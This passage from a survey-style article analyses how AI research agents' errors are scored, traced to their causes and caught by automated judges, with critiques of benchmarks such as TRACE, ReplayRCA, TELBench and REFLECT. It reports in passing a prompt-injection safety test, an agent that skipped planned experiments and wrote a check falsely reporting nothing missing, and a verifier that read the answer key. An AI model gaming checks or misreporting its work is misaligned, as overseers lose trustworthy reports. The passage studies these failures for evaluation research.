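The size term is the questionable part of the formula. A cluster is large when many passages make the same point, while a unique point may form a cluster of one passage. If five web pages repeat a press release about the drug and one trial finds no effect, the penalty for ignoring the trial is a sixth of the penalty for ignoring a cluster of six passages, all else being equal. Yet Zhan and colleagues found that agents neglect small clusters more. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters, agents ignored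 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones, even though the two groups were almost equally relevant. They call this a bias toward repeated information, but their own penalty has the same bias because it treats neglecting rare evidence as less serious.

SCHEMA's weighting has a similar problem, since popular research topics have more links. In science, a single contrary result can matter more than many agreeing ones.

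### TRACE and the weakest link

In SCHEMA, a serious error can disappear into an average. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, try to prevent this by multiplying scores instead of adding them. They define the utility of a run as

U = A × √(E × C),

where A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, E is efficiency and C is what they call cognitive quality. Because the parts are multiplied, a run that does very badly on one of them can't make up for it with the other.

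Efficiency falls as the agent takes more actions, and falls faster when it makes several similar searches in a row without learning anything. Cognitive quality is the average of two scores. The first is grounding, which covers the claims in the final answer. A small model estimates the probability pᵢ that the cited evidence supports claim i, and the grounding score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

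G = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The second score, robustness, measures how quickly an agent recovers from planted misinformation. It is e^(−0.1D), where D is the average number of steps the agent needs to recover. An agent that averages five steps scores 0.61.

If nine claims have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.89 but the geometric mean is 0.63. The geometric mean therefore penalizes a single unsupported claim more, but the size of the penalty depends on how low the small model's estimate is. If the estimate for the bad claim is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the geometric mean drops to 0.39, although both estimates mean that the evidence doesn't support the claim. Padding also raises the geometric mean. With 99 good claims around it, the claim at 0.01 only brings the score down to 0.95.

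TRACE gives a run with a wrong answer a score of zero, however good the research was. It therefore can't measure the quality of a careful study that reaches a mistaken conclusion, which is common in science. SCHEMA by default scores only runs with wrong answers, so the two methods would never both give a meaningful score to the same run. TRACE also can't assess research questions that have no answer key, because it needs the correct answer both to set A and to judge whether each search was informative.

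Chen and colleagues use the score to argue that accuracy creates a "high-score illusion". On 500 of their own tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the most correct answers of the open models they tested, 65.8%, but had a utility of only 0.65. AgentFounder-30B got 60.1% right and had a utility of 0.81. The difference comes mostly from efficiency, where the models scored 0.68 and 0.88, while their grounding scores were much closer, at 0.90 and 0.95. DeepSeek's low utility therefore reflects the length of its runs and the resources they used far more than unsound reasoning. An agent that repeated a search to check a result could also lose points for inefficiency.

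These utilities also don't fit the formula. If wrong answers score zero and AgentFounder was right 60.1% of the time, its average utility over all tasks could hardly exceed 0.60. Chen and colleagues may have averaged over successful runs only. Multiplying each model's accuracy by √(E × C), using the published averages, roughly estimates its average utility with failures included. This gives about 0.54 for both AgentFounder and WebSailor-V2-30B, and about 0.50 for DeepSeek. The three models differ much less on this estimate than in the published ranking.

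### Asking people how serious an error is

Translation assessors graded errors by severity long before research agents existed. They commonly label an error minor, major or critical according to how badly it would mislead or harm the reader, and assign each class a fixed number of points. The label doesn't depend on how well known the subject is, so a mistranslated dose is critical even if the drug is obscure.

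In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had people grade agents' errors in much the same way. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging read 148 runs in which agents built on o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet searched for information or fixed software bugs. They marked 841 errors and rated the impact of each as low, medium or high. For example, they rated the impact as low when an agent printed the first 20 characters of a list of files instead of the list itself, and as high when an agent stated, without checking, that a variable didn't contain the file paths it had expected.

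The severity ratings show that a simple count of errors can be badly misleading. Formatting mistakes and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of all errors, but the annotators rated about 44% of these as low severity. Failures of the outside services that agents rely on were rare, but Deshpande and colleagues warn that they can be catastrophic because an agent often can't recover from them.

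Unlike a count of links, human ratings take an error's context into account. But rating a run takes 30 to 40 minutes, and the annotators have to agree on what they are rating. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) criticises the TRAIL annotations for inconsistent error locations and overlapping categories, such as "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance". These criticisms concern the type and location of an error more than its impact rating, but an annotator who is unsure what went wrong will also struggle to rate its impact.

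The same paper distinguishes between recording errors to improve an agent and recording them to judge a run. A developer wants to know about every formatting slip, because one that recurs in hundreds of runs is worth fixing. But the slip shouldn't lower the score of a run whose reasoning it didn't affect. An evaluator could therefore keep a complete list of errors for the developer and count only the consequential ones when deciding whether to trust a run.

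### Checking weights against expert judgment

The weights in a severity score are assumptions made by its designer, and they need testing. Feng and colleagues didn't test theirs. Chen and colleagues weight efficiency and cognitive quality equally and report no comparison with human ratings. They prove that a geometric mean falls sharply when one of its components approaches zero, but this doesn't show that a scientist would judge the same run to be that bad.

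Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*, did compare a severity-weighted score with expert opinion. Their framework, MedTraj, scores a model's reasoning about medical questions. The good qualities have weights that add up to 1, with the most, 0.30, for coherence. The bad ones are hallucination, with a weight of 0.60, and invalid steps, with 0.40. Zhu and colleagues chose these weights themselves, on the grounds that made-up medical claims can lead to harmful decisions. They subtract the bad total S⁻ from the good total S⁺ and convert the result into a value between 0 and 1:

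V = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(S⁺ − S⁻)))

They then recruited three geriatricians and gave each of them 300 pieces of reasoning about 100 questions on elderly patients. Each question had one piece with a high value, one with a medium value and one with a low value. Without seeing the values, the doctors rated each piece for evidence, traceability, hallucinations and overall professionalism. All three gave better ratings to the reasoning with higher values.

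This is good evidence that the total score is meaningful but weak evidence for the individual weights, because almost any weighting would rank clearly good reasoning above clearly bad reasoning, as doctors would. Testing whether hallucination should have a weight of 0.60 and invalid steps 0.40 would require pairs that differ only in those two faults.

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the score is a poor measure of harm. They damaged sound reasoning in several ways and scored it again. Inserting irrelevant steps, or replacing steps with ones from another question, lowered the score by 27% to 51%. Multiplying the numbers in the reasoning by a random factor between 2 and 10 lowered it by only 4% to 7%. Yet in medicine, a tenfold dosing error can kill, while an irrelevant paragraph mostly wastes the reader's time. The altered numbers may have lowered the score so little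 partly because the judge, the small model Qwen3-8B, did not detect them, and weighting cannot correct for undetected errors.

The same experiment shows why planting errors in a finished text can't reveal how far they spread. Wrong steps lowered the value more when placed after the correct reasoning (to 0.477) than before it (to 0.540). But the correct steps were already written, so the model could not build on an early mistake. SCHEMA's weights are based on the assumption that it will.

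SCHEMA's weights would be fairly easy to test against expert opinion. Researchers could show biologists pairs of false claims from the same run, one about a hub and one about a rare concept, and ask which would do more damage to a study that relied on it. If the biologists chose the claim about the hub only about half the time, the number of links would not indicate severity. Testing the weights against actual consequences is harder, because researchers would have to correct one false claim at a time, let the agent continue, and count how many of its later conclusions changed.

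## Finding the step that caused a failure

An auditor may know every error in a failed run, and how serious each one looks, without knowing which of them caused the failure. Developers need to know the cause to fix the agent, and scientists need to know it to decide how much of the work to redo.

Suppose the agent that misread the drug concentration made three mistakes in a longer run:

- At step 3, it gives the wrong publication year for a paper, and it never uses the year again.
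- At step 6, it misreads the concentration, and it bases every later calculation on that figure.
- At step 15, it opens the supplier's data sheet, which gives the correct concentration, and fails to notice the conflict.

The misread concentration is the first consequential error, although the wrong year came before it. Correcting the agent at either step 6 or step 15 could change the outcome. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes TRAJDEBUG, a method that separates harmless errors from consequential ones by tracking what happens to each error later in the run.

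Failure attribution is the search for the step that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced automated failure attribution for systems in which several agents work together. It compares three ways for a language model to read a log: all at once, one step at a time until it finds a mistake, or by repeatedly splitting the log in half and choosing the half that contains the mistake. Later researchers often look for the mistake step, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure.

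That definition is causal, but the answer keys usually record what annotators concluded from reading a finished log. A model can also match these keys without understanding the failure. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites an analysis by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets. That strategy was right about as often as chance on the failures where a rerun could confirm the decisive step.

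### Rerunning from an edited step

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected cause by editing one part of a recorded run, letting the agent continue from there, and seeing whether the outcome changes. Feng and colleagues do this in three stages, which they name after a standard procedure for reasoning about causes:

1. **Abduction.** If the agent's answer is wrong, a second model extracts the claims from every step and checks them against papers and web pages. It lists the claims that several independent sources refute, together with a correction and the evidence for it.
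2. **Intervention.** A planner model ranks the listed claims by how much it expects them to matter, chooses one or more, and edits them. It leaves the rest of the text unchanged.
3. **Prediction.** A debugging tool restores the agent's context and memory to the point just before the edit. The agent then continues from the edited step and writes everything after it afresh.

If the new answer is correct, Feng and colleagues certify the edited claims as the root cause. If it is still wrong, the planner edits different claims, or more of them, until an edit corrects the answer or the attempts run out.

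They applied the method to Intern-S1-Pro's 141 failures on the 346 protein questions. Replay repaired 65 of them, or 46.1%.

| Type of failure | Runs | Repaired | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong link between evidence and answer | 68 | 33 | 48.5% |
| Error of fact | 36 | 13 | 36.1% |
| Other wrong answers | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Stuck in a loop of tool calls | 29 | 12 | 41.4% |
| No answer | 2 | 1 | 50.0% |

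In the most common type of failure, the agent finds the right evidence but connects it to the wrong answer. For example, it might read a paper about building three-dimensional images from a series of tilted views, then choose the option about super-resolution microscopy.

The replay discards all the later steps, so they can't inherit a false premise and amplify it, which is how Feng and colleagues explain why errors of fact are harder to repair. A more likely explanation is that the model learned the false fact in training and states it again after the edit, or that the correction itself was poor. The difference may also be due to chance, since with so few runs a 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gap extends from about −7 to +32 points.

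### What a changed answer proves

A repaired run shows that the agent could still reach the right answer from the middle of its work, but not that the edited claim caused the failure. The agent might have answered correctly on a second try without any edit. Feng and colleagues don't report any reruns without edits, which would show how often this happens.

Other studies suggest that failed runs can often succeed when rerun without a correction. Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs of office tasks at random steps without changing the agent's original action, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. They also cite a study in which unguided reruns repaired only 6.9% of failures. The rate varies too much between tasks to take a figure from another study and subtract it from SCHEMA's 46.1%.

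Repeated attempts make lucky repairs more likely. If each attempt had a 12% chance of success whatever the planner edited, five independent attempts would repair 47% of the failures. A fair control would give the unedited runs as many attempts as the edited ones. The planner can also change several claims at once, and then it's unclear which changes mattered when the answer is correct.

The edits may do more than correct a claim. In the formal description, the planner replaces a false claim with its verified correction. But in the rewriting prompt they label "Production" in the paper's appendix, Feng and colleagues instruct a model to replace the flawed argument with "a short first-person reflection that reopens the decision". The reflection must say that the evidence did not support the earlier inference, restate the point correctly, and invite the agent to re-examine the alternatives.

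The agent therefore receives a correction, a reason to doubt its argument and a prompt to choose again, all at once. On a multiple-choice question, the doubt alone could help. The replay happens only when the first answer was wrong, so an agent that drops that answer has eliminated one wrong option. If it then picks another at random, it has a one in three chance of being right with four options, or one in five with six.

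To keep the reflection from giving the answer away, Feng and colleagues forbid the rewriting model to mention option labels or name an answer, and they discard any rewrite that does. However, in one of their examples of good practice, the agent notes that the paper reports three-dimensional reconstructions and resolves to "pick the one that describes that reconstruction workflow", which identifies the correct option almost as clearly as its letter would.

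Researchers could separate these effects by comparing four versions of each replay: one with no edit, one with only an expression of doubt added, one with only the claim corrected, and one with both changes. If correcting the claim alone fixed many more runs than adding doubt alone, that would be good evidence that the false claims helped cause the failures.

### Replay with a control

Canale and Soulis built ReplayRCA around such a comparison. Small agents perform simulated office tasks for an online shop, such as working out refunds for late deliveries. When an agent fails, a stronger model reads the log and proposes one replacement action at one step. The program restores the shop's records to their state before that step and lets the agent continue five times with the new action and five times with the original one. The score is

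repair effect = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

Thirteen models diagnosed the same 62 failures, which the researchers had selected because the agents rarely recovered from them without help. Grok 4.7 had the largest repair effect, 51.3 percentage points, compared with 42.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 36.1 for Claude Fable 5.1. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting.

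In one task, an agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed to send a customer a correct email about compensation. Nine of the 13 models proposed a new email at step 43, and seven of these emails led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the original email. Claude Fable 5.1 instead had the agent look up an order nine steps earlier, at step 34, which raised its success from none in five to three in five.

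Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed. With the original refund, three of five continuations succeeded. An unedited rerun from step 42 therefore did much better than one from step 43, so a control must restart at the same step as the repair.

The model that agrees most with others about where runs went wrong also may not be the best at repairing them. In 87% of cases, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models. It would have ranked first by agreement, but it ranked eighth by repair effect. An answer key that accepts only one step can therefore reject a diagnosis that would have fixed the run.

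A single changed answer is weak evidence in any system with random variation. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore has the agent redo a step under the same conditions and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, note that *Causal Agent Replay* validated the method only on two artificial causal models.

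Pakhomov and Nijkamp also argue that researchers should measure how faithfully a replay restores the original run, and their experiment shows why. They saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then continued from each with a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

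The saved states omitted the environment's position in its random number sequence, and restoring that position removed all the differences. The final grade was the same in every condition, so a researcher looking only at outcomes would have missed the problem. Feng and colleagues call their frozen context "an architectural guarantee", but they don't report a comparison between restored and original runs. Freezing an agent's memory also doesn't freeze the web, so a search repeated a week later may return different pages.

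### Reading the log with DRIFT

Replay is often impossible or too expensive. Outsiders can't restore the internal state of a commercial product, and Feng and colleagues applied their method only to a sample of failures because of its cost. The alternative is to read the log and infer which error caused the failure.

Wang and colleagues created TELBench, a test of this ability, in June 2026. They took 465 questions from three web research benchmarks and ran each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in two scaffolds. They then divided the resulting 2,790 trajectories into spans. Two language models from different companies proposed likely errors, and two experts checked the proposals against the full log, added errors the models had missed and settled disagreements.

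The annotators found at least one error in each of 1,890 trajectories, including some that ended in a correct answer. Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 of these for the test, 600 easy and 400 hard, with an average of about 12 spans each. They kept only trajectories whose errors a reader could verify from the log and whose spans had clear boundaries. Because every trajectory in the test contains an error, the scores don't measure how often an auditor would report an error in a trajectory that has none.

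Wang and colleagues also built an auditing system, DRIFT, which follows an agent's claims through the log in three main stages:

- The Claim Keeper reads the whole log and records each claim that affects a decision. It notes where the agent introduced the claim, where the claim first became consequential, and which later spans used it.
- The Support Seeker compares each consequential claim with the evidence in the log and labels its support as direct, weak, missing or conflicting.
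- The Dependency Tracer looks for places where the agent treated a poorly supported claim as settled. It flags the spans that commit to the claim, reuse it or build it into the answer.

One of the test questions describes a snooker match by its players' scores, the year the loser turned professional and the referee's career. The agent settles on the final of the 2021 UK Championship in span 1, before checking most of these conditions, and calls it a strong candidate in span 3. In span 7, it uses the year Zhao Xintong turned professional to satisfy the condition about the loser, although Zhao won the match. Its final answer, in span 8, still relies on that match. The annotators marked all four spans as errors.

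Most of the simpler auditors flagged only span 7, where the contradiction is obvious. With Claude or DeepSeek as its model, DRIFT flagged all four spans and nothing else. Feedback based only on span 7 might lead the agent to look up the loser's year, when it should have been looking for another match since span 1.

TELBench measures this difference with F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged spans that are errors, and recall R, the share of errors that the auditor flagged:

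F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Flagging only span 7 gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. A separate score measures how often the earliest span an auditor flags is the earliest error. The table compares DRIFT with a single prompt that asks the same model to read the log and list the errors. Its figures are percentages.

| Model reading the log | F1: single prompt | F1: DRIFT | First error: single prompt | First error: DRIFT |
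|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 54.9 | 11.3 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 50.5 | 10.3 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 14.9 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 48.4 | 15.7 | 19.9 |

DRIFT finds many more errors, but even its best version misses the first one about three times in four. On the hard runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with DRIFT found the first error only 12% of the time, while picking one of 12 spans at random would find it about 8% of the time. The first-error score is strict because a false alarm before the first error makes the auditor wrong, even if it also flags the true first error.

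The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 30 percentage points in both error localisation and first-error accuracy. The table supports this for F1, but the largest gain in first-error accuracy is 13.4 points. None of these auditing models is among the strongest of December 2026, so current models may do better.

DRIFT's structure seems to matter more than simply using more tokens. When both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, used almost twice as many tokens as DRIFT and had an F1 of 29.8%.

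### Causes and coincidences

DRIFT can show that an agent reused a false claim, but not that the run would have succeeded without it. The snooker agent might have chosen another wrong match if someone had ruled out the first. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a reader of a finished log can't tell whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it.

In one set of safety tests, attackers hide malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. The instructions arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also arrived that way in 84.6% of the labelled test tasks. The first figure therefore mostly reflects how the designers built the test, and it is weak evidence that agents trust such responses too much.

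Some methods use the log to predict whether correcting a step would have changed the outcome, without rerunning the agent. *DeFA* (2026) describes one that maps how errors spread through a run, then has a language model judge whether a correct alternative at each suspect step would have led to success. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, compares two rankings at step 16 and reports the resulting count at step 19. The method identifies the comparison at step 16 as the cause of the failure, as the human annotators did. That conclusion is sensible, but the agent never reran the comparison, so the prediction that a correct one would have led to success is untested.

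### Diagnosing failed searches

SearchAuditBench, which Liang and colleagues released in August 2026, tests whether an auditor can use the log of a failed search to repair it. It contains the 1,243 failed searches they collected from eight open-weight models. For each one, the auditor has to name the critical step, choose one of six root causes, and write instructions for continuing from that step. The auditor is told that the answer was wrong but isn't shown the correct one.

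The critical step is the earliest decision that establishes the failure. If it were corrected, a competent agent could reach the right answer. Annotators also marked a short window of acceptable steps around it, averaging 4.3 messages in runs that averaged 73. Only one person labelled each run, starting from suggestions by Claude Opus 4.6, so it is unknown how often two people would have chosen the same step.

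Liang and colleagues began with 1,674 wrong answers and discarded about a quarter, some because the question was faulty or the log was incomplete, and others because several errors mattered about equally. Excluding the cases with several errors makes scoring easier, but those are the failures for which naming a single step is most misleading. The drug calculation might be one of them, since the agent misread one source and later overlooked another that could have corrected the mistake.

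The auditing system SearchAuditor makes three passes over each log. One reads the log as a whole, one works backwards from conditions in the question that the agent never verified, and one works forwards to find the first decision that led to the failure. Another model call then compares the three reports with the original messages and chooses a diagnosis. Using a vote instead lowered exact accuracy from 49.0% to 44.3% on a sample of 300 runs.

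| Result with GPT-5.5 on all 1,243 runs | One reading of the log | SearchAuditor |
|---|---|---|
| Exact critical step | 38.3% | 44.9% |
| Step within the accepted window | 51.9% | 58.7% |
| Step in window and correct root cause | 32.9% | 38.1% |
| Step, cause and repair all acceptable | 26.6% | 32.3% |

SearchAuditor found the exact step less often with Claude Opus 4.8 (39.9%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (36.1%). These scores can't be compared with TELBench's because the two tests use different runs, labels and scoring rules.

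The labels suggest that agents more often mishandle evidence than fail to find it. The most common cause of failure, at 27.2%, was poor handling of candidate answers, such as settling on one that matched only some of the clues. Annotators blamed a gap in the search for only 22.8% of the failures. In a quarter of all runs, the correct answer appeared word for word in something the agent had retrieved.

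Almost 46% of the critical errors came in the final third of the run, but Zhan and colleagues found that most of the errors that start a chain of errors came in the first third of Gemini's and OpenAI's runs. The two studies used different agents and questions, but both findings could be right, because an early error can lead to others without yet determining the answer.

### Testing a diagnosis by resuming the run

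Liang and colleagues then tested SearchAuditor's diagnoses by giving them to the agents that had failed. They used 335 new questions about recently published facts. Kimi-K2.6 answered 213 of them incorrectly, and Quest-35B, a smaller model, answered 300 incorrectly. In the guided versions, the agent kept its work up to the step SearchAuditor had identified as the cause of the failure, received a message, and continued. The table gives the number of wrong answers each approach corrected.

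| What the agent received | Kimi-K2.6 (of 213) | Quest-35B (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh start with no advice | 20 | 15 |
| "Reconsider your approach carefully before continuing" | 12 | 14 |
| Repair advice from one reading of the log | 9 | 11 |
| Repair advice from SearchAuditor | 37 | 31 |

For Kimi-K2.6, SearchAuditor's specific advice corrected about three times as many answers as a general instruction to reconsider. Both were inserted at the same step, so the difference comes from the content of the advice, not the choice of step. This result is better evidence for a diagnosis than SCHEMA's repair rate, because SearchAuditor had no access to the correct answers and the experiment included controls.

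The results also suggest that doubt alone has little effect in an open-ended search, where rejecting one answer leaves many others. The effect could be larger on SCHEMA's multiple-choice questions. The experiment didn't have agents continue from the blamed step without any message, so it can't show whether the general instruction helped, hurt or had no effect.

Both agents corrected fewer answers when resumed with advice from a single reading of the log than when restarted from scratch. Liang and colleagues suggest that a resumed agent still has the earlier text that misled it, and that inaccurate advice makes it more likely to stick to that reasoning. A developer who doubts the diagnosis may therefore do better to restart the run.

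## How reliable automated judges of steps are

Most of the audits described so far rely on a judge model at some point. SCHEMA's severity scores and AutoResearchEval's failure rates would be different if the judge missed half the errors or reported errors that weren't there.

### How researchers test a judge

To test a judge, researchers need material in which they already know where the errors are. They can plant errors in good work or have people label the errors that agents made on their own.

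Planting errors in sound reasoning to test a judge takes little effort and leaves little doubt about the right answer. For example, a researcher changes 20 mg to 2 mg in a correct calculation, records the location, and checks whether the judge finds the error. But because the researcher chooses the errors, they may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents really make.

Human labels cover real errors, but people miss some errors and disagree about others. Researchers therefore often have two people label the same material independently and measure their agreement, usually with Cohen's kappa. If experts disagree about whether a step is wrong, no automated judge can agree with all of them. High agreement doesn't prove the labels are accurate, because two people can overlook the same mistake.

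The results usually appear as precision and recall, which TELBench combines into its F1 score. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 steps in a set of logs are wrong, and a judge flags 80 steps, 40 of which really are wrong.

- Precision is 40 / 80 = 50%, because half of the flagged steps are wrong.
- Recall is 40 / 50 = 80%, because the judge flagged 40 of the 50 wrong steps.

This judge classifies 950 of the 1,000 steps correctly, but a judge that never flags anything would score the same. Overall accuracy therefore means little when errors are rare, and interpreting a figure like the 87.3% that Zhan and colleagues report for their claim check on SciFact-Open requires knowing the mix of true and false claims.

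Precision also depends on how common errors are. The judge in the example wrongly flags 40 of 950 correct steps, or about 4%. If half of the 1,000 steps were wrong and the judge flagged wrong and correct steps at the same rates as before, it would flag 400 wrong steps and about 21 correct ones, and its precision would be 95% instead of 50%. A test set with many errors can therefore make a judge's warnings look much more trustworthy than they would be on ordinary logs.

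### Planted errors in research logs

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) introduced REFLECT, a test of judges that evaluate research agents. It contains 472 pairs, each consisting of an agent's log or final report and a copy in which a language model has planted one error. Two people checked that the copy contained the intended error, that the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other major problem. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.86.

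| Location | Planted errors | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Inventing evidence, omitting relevant evidence, repeating searches, reflecting without noticing gaps | 140 |
| Tool use | Choosing the wrong tool, dropping a condition, entering a wrong value, getting irrelevant results, citing the wrong source, adding facts found in no source | 132 |
| Final report | Wrong citations, missing evidence, false facts, incomplete coverage, straying off topic, poor writing, incoherence | 200 |

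The judge scores the two versions separately and succeeds only if it gives the original a higher score. The table shows the success rates of six of the 14 judges, in percent.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
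| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 |

The best results in the three columns are 45.7%, 54.5% and 47.5%, and no judge is best in all three. GPT-5.3-Codex did best on tool use but caught only about a quarter of the reasoning errors. Detection also varied by type of error. GPT-5.4 detected the wrong choice of tool in 10 of 11 pairs, but no judge caught much more than half of the wrong citations and unsupported facts in the tool-use set.

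These figures are low partly because REFLECT counts a tie between the original log and the flawed one as a failure. The judge rates a whole log from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as coherence, and one bad step among many may not change any of the ratings. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning pairs. Random scores would sometimes favour the original, so it probably gave most pairs equal scores. A judge might still find a flaw too small to change its scores if it were asked to list the errors.

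Judges did better when they scored one step at a time. GPT-5.4's success on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. However, REFLECT gave the judge the edited step to score. An auditor of a real log has to score every step, and REFLECT doesn't measure the false alarms this would produce. Reading the whole log still worked better for some faults, such as a reflection that misses gaps in the evidence, because they are hard to see in a single step.

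Some of the planted errors are also odd tests of a judge. One changes "admits" to "admit", which a judge of research could reasonably ignore. Another swaps two citation numbers, which a judge could notice only by comparing the claims with their sources. A third replaces selenate with selenite, a different selenium compound, in a sentence about fertiliser. This is a serious scientific error, but a judge needs to know some chemistry to catch it.

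### Finding flawed runs by flagging nearly all of them

Jeon and colleagues tested GraphRail on errors that agents had made on their own. People labelled 500 runs in which the Search-R1 agent answered questions from HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia, and found flaws in 274 of them. GraphRail and several language models then judged whether each run as a whole was flawed.

GPT-4.1-mini had a precision of 82.8% and a recall of 56.2%. GraphRail, which compares graphs by fixed rules, had a precision of 58.1% and a recall of 96.0% with its mid-sized extractor.

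| Method | Flawed runs flagged (of 274) | Sound runs flagged (of 226) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 154 | 32 | 82.8% | 56.2% |
| GraphRail | 263 | 190 | 58.1% | 96.0% |
| Flagging every run | 274 | 226 | 54.8% | 100% |

GraphRail flagged 84% of the sound runs, so its precision is only about three percentage points higher than if it had flagged every run. Someone rereading every run it flagged would reread 453 of the 500. Using GPT-4.1-mini's flags instead, they would reread 186 runs but miss 120 flawed ones.

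Jeon and colleagues argue that missing a flawed run is worse than a false alarm, so they compare methods with a score that strongly favours recall:

F₆ = 37PR / (36P + R)

Flagging every run as flawed would score 97.8% on this measure, above both GraphRail (94.3%) and GPT-4.1-mini (56.7%), so a useless method would rank first. The same is true for Search-R1's runs on the other two question sets, where an even larger share were flawed.

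GraphRail does give more consistent results. Jeon and colleagues repeated the audits five times with different random seeds. At the higher of two randomness settings, GraphRail's recall had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, compared with 8.1 for Self-RAG, one of the language models in the comparison. When a judge's recall varies that much, a developer can mistake random variation in the judge for an improvement in the agent.

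### Near-perfect recall on policy papers

In September 2026, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, two economists at the University of Zurich, reported far better results in *Verifying the Verifiers*, which describes a benchmark called CRED. They had used AI to write 1,000 papers on the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies, and they couldn't afford to have experts review them all. They therefore wrote a codebook of the errors such papers can contain and measured how many of these errors automated verifiers found.

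The first reasoning models found around 30% of errors. By February 2026, about eighteen months later, the best models found five in six. In July, Codex 5.6 Sol found the error in 99% of papers with a single planted error. The lowest price of finding half the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% figure doesn't show how many false alarms Codex 5.6 Sol raises, because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an earlier model, Codex 5.5. They also found that recall drops when a paper contains more than one error, and that the verifiers' confidence scores are too unreliable to decide which papers a person should check.

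### Why 99% doesn't carry over to agent logs

Newer judges explain part of the gap between CRED and the tests on logs, since Codex 5.6 Sol is far newer than GPT-4.1-mini. The material and the task must matter as well, because the best models of February 2026 already found five in six of CRED's errors, while judges from around the same time, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex, found only about a quarter to a half of REFLECT's.

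Both CRED and REFLECT use planted errors, so planting alone can't explain the difference either. A list of specific things to look for may help. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) describes a test with 33 planted flaws, all variations on 11 problems in one artificial study. The model found 29 of the flaws when it checked for each kind of problem separately, and 24 when it looked for everything in one pass. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, found 31. The paper warns that these rates don't apply to real papers in general, and recall alone can't distinguish an accurate judge from one that flags everything.

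Errors that agents make on their own are often harder to isolate. When Claude Fable 5 left out four planned experiments and then wrote a program that reported nothing was missing, no single sentence contained the whole mistake. Fei and colleagues found that real runs also contain many errors at once. CRED's headline figure, in contrast, comes from papers with one error each.

A paper is also easier to judge than a log because its author has chosen what to assert, whereas a log mixes assertions with guesses that the agent later drops.

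Detecting an error is easier than identifying the step where the first error occurred. On TELBench, the best version of DRIFT identified the first error in only 24.1% of runs. An auditor can reasonably expect a current model to be much better at checking whether a finished paper contains a known type of error than at finding where a 70-step search went wrong. Testing the newest verifiers on both finished papers and search runs would show how much of this gap remains.

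### Judges that open the files and run the code

A judge doesn't have to rely on reading. In November 2026, Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues released *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study of 936 agents that did research for twelve weeks in 35 laboratories. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded their own journal.

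The journal's referees, which saw only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, a recall of 69%. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the authors had disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor, also an agent, remarked that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If the objections to corrected drafts count as false alarms, the referees' precision was 52%. That figure may be a little harsh, since a disclosed limitation can still be a weakness.

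Running code settled many of these disputes. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Criticisms the referees called major overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. The referees' severity ratings were therefore somewhat informative, but about half of the major criticisms did not overturn the conclusion.

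Reading the code can be enough to find serious problems. During an outage that stopped the referees, the editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one submission, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.

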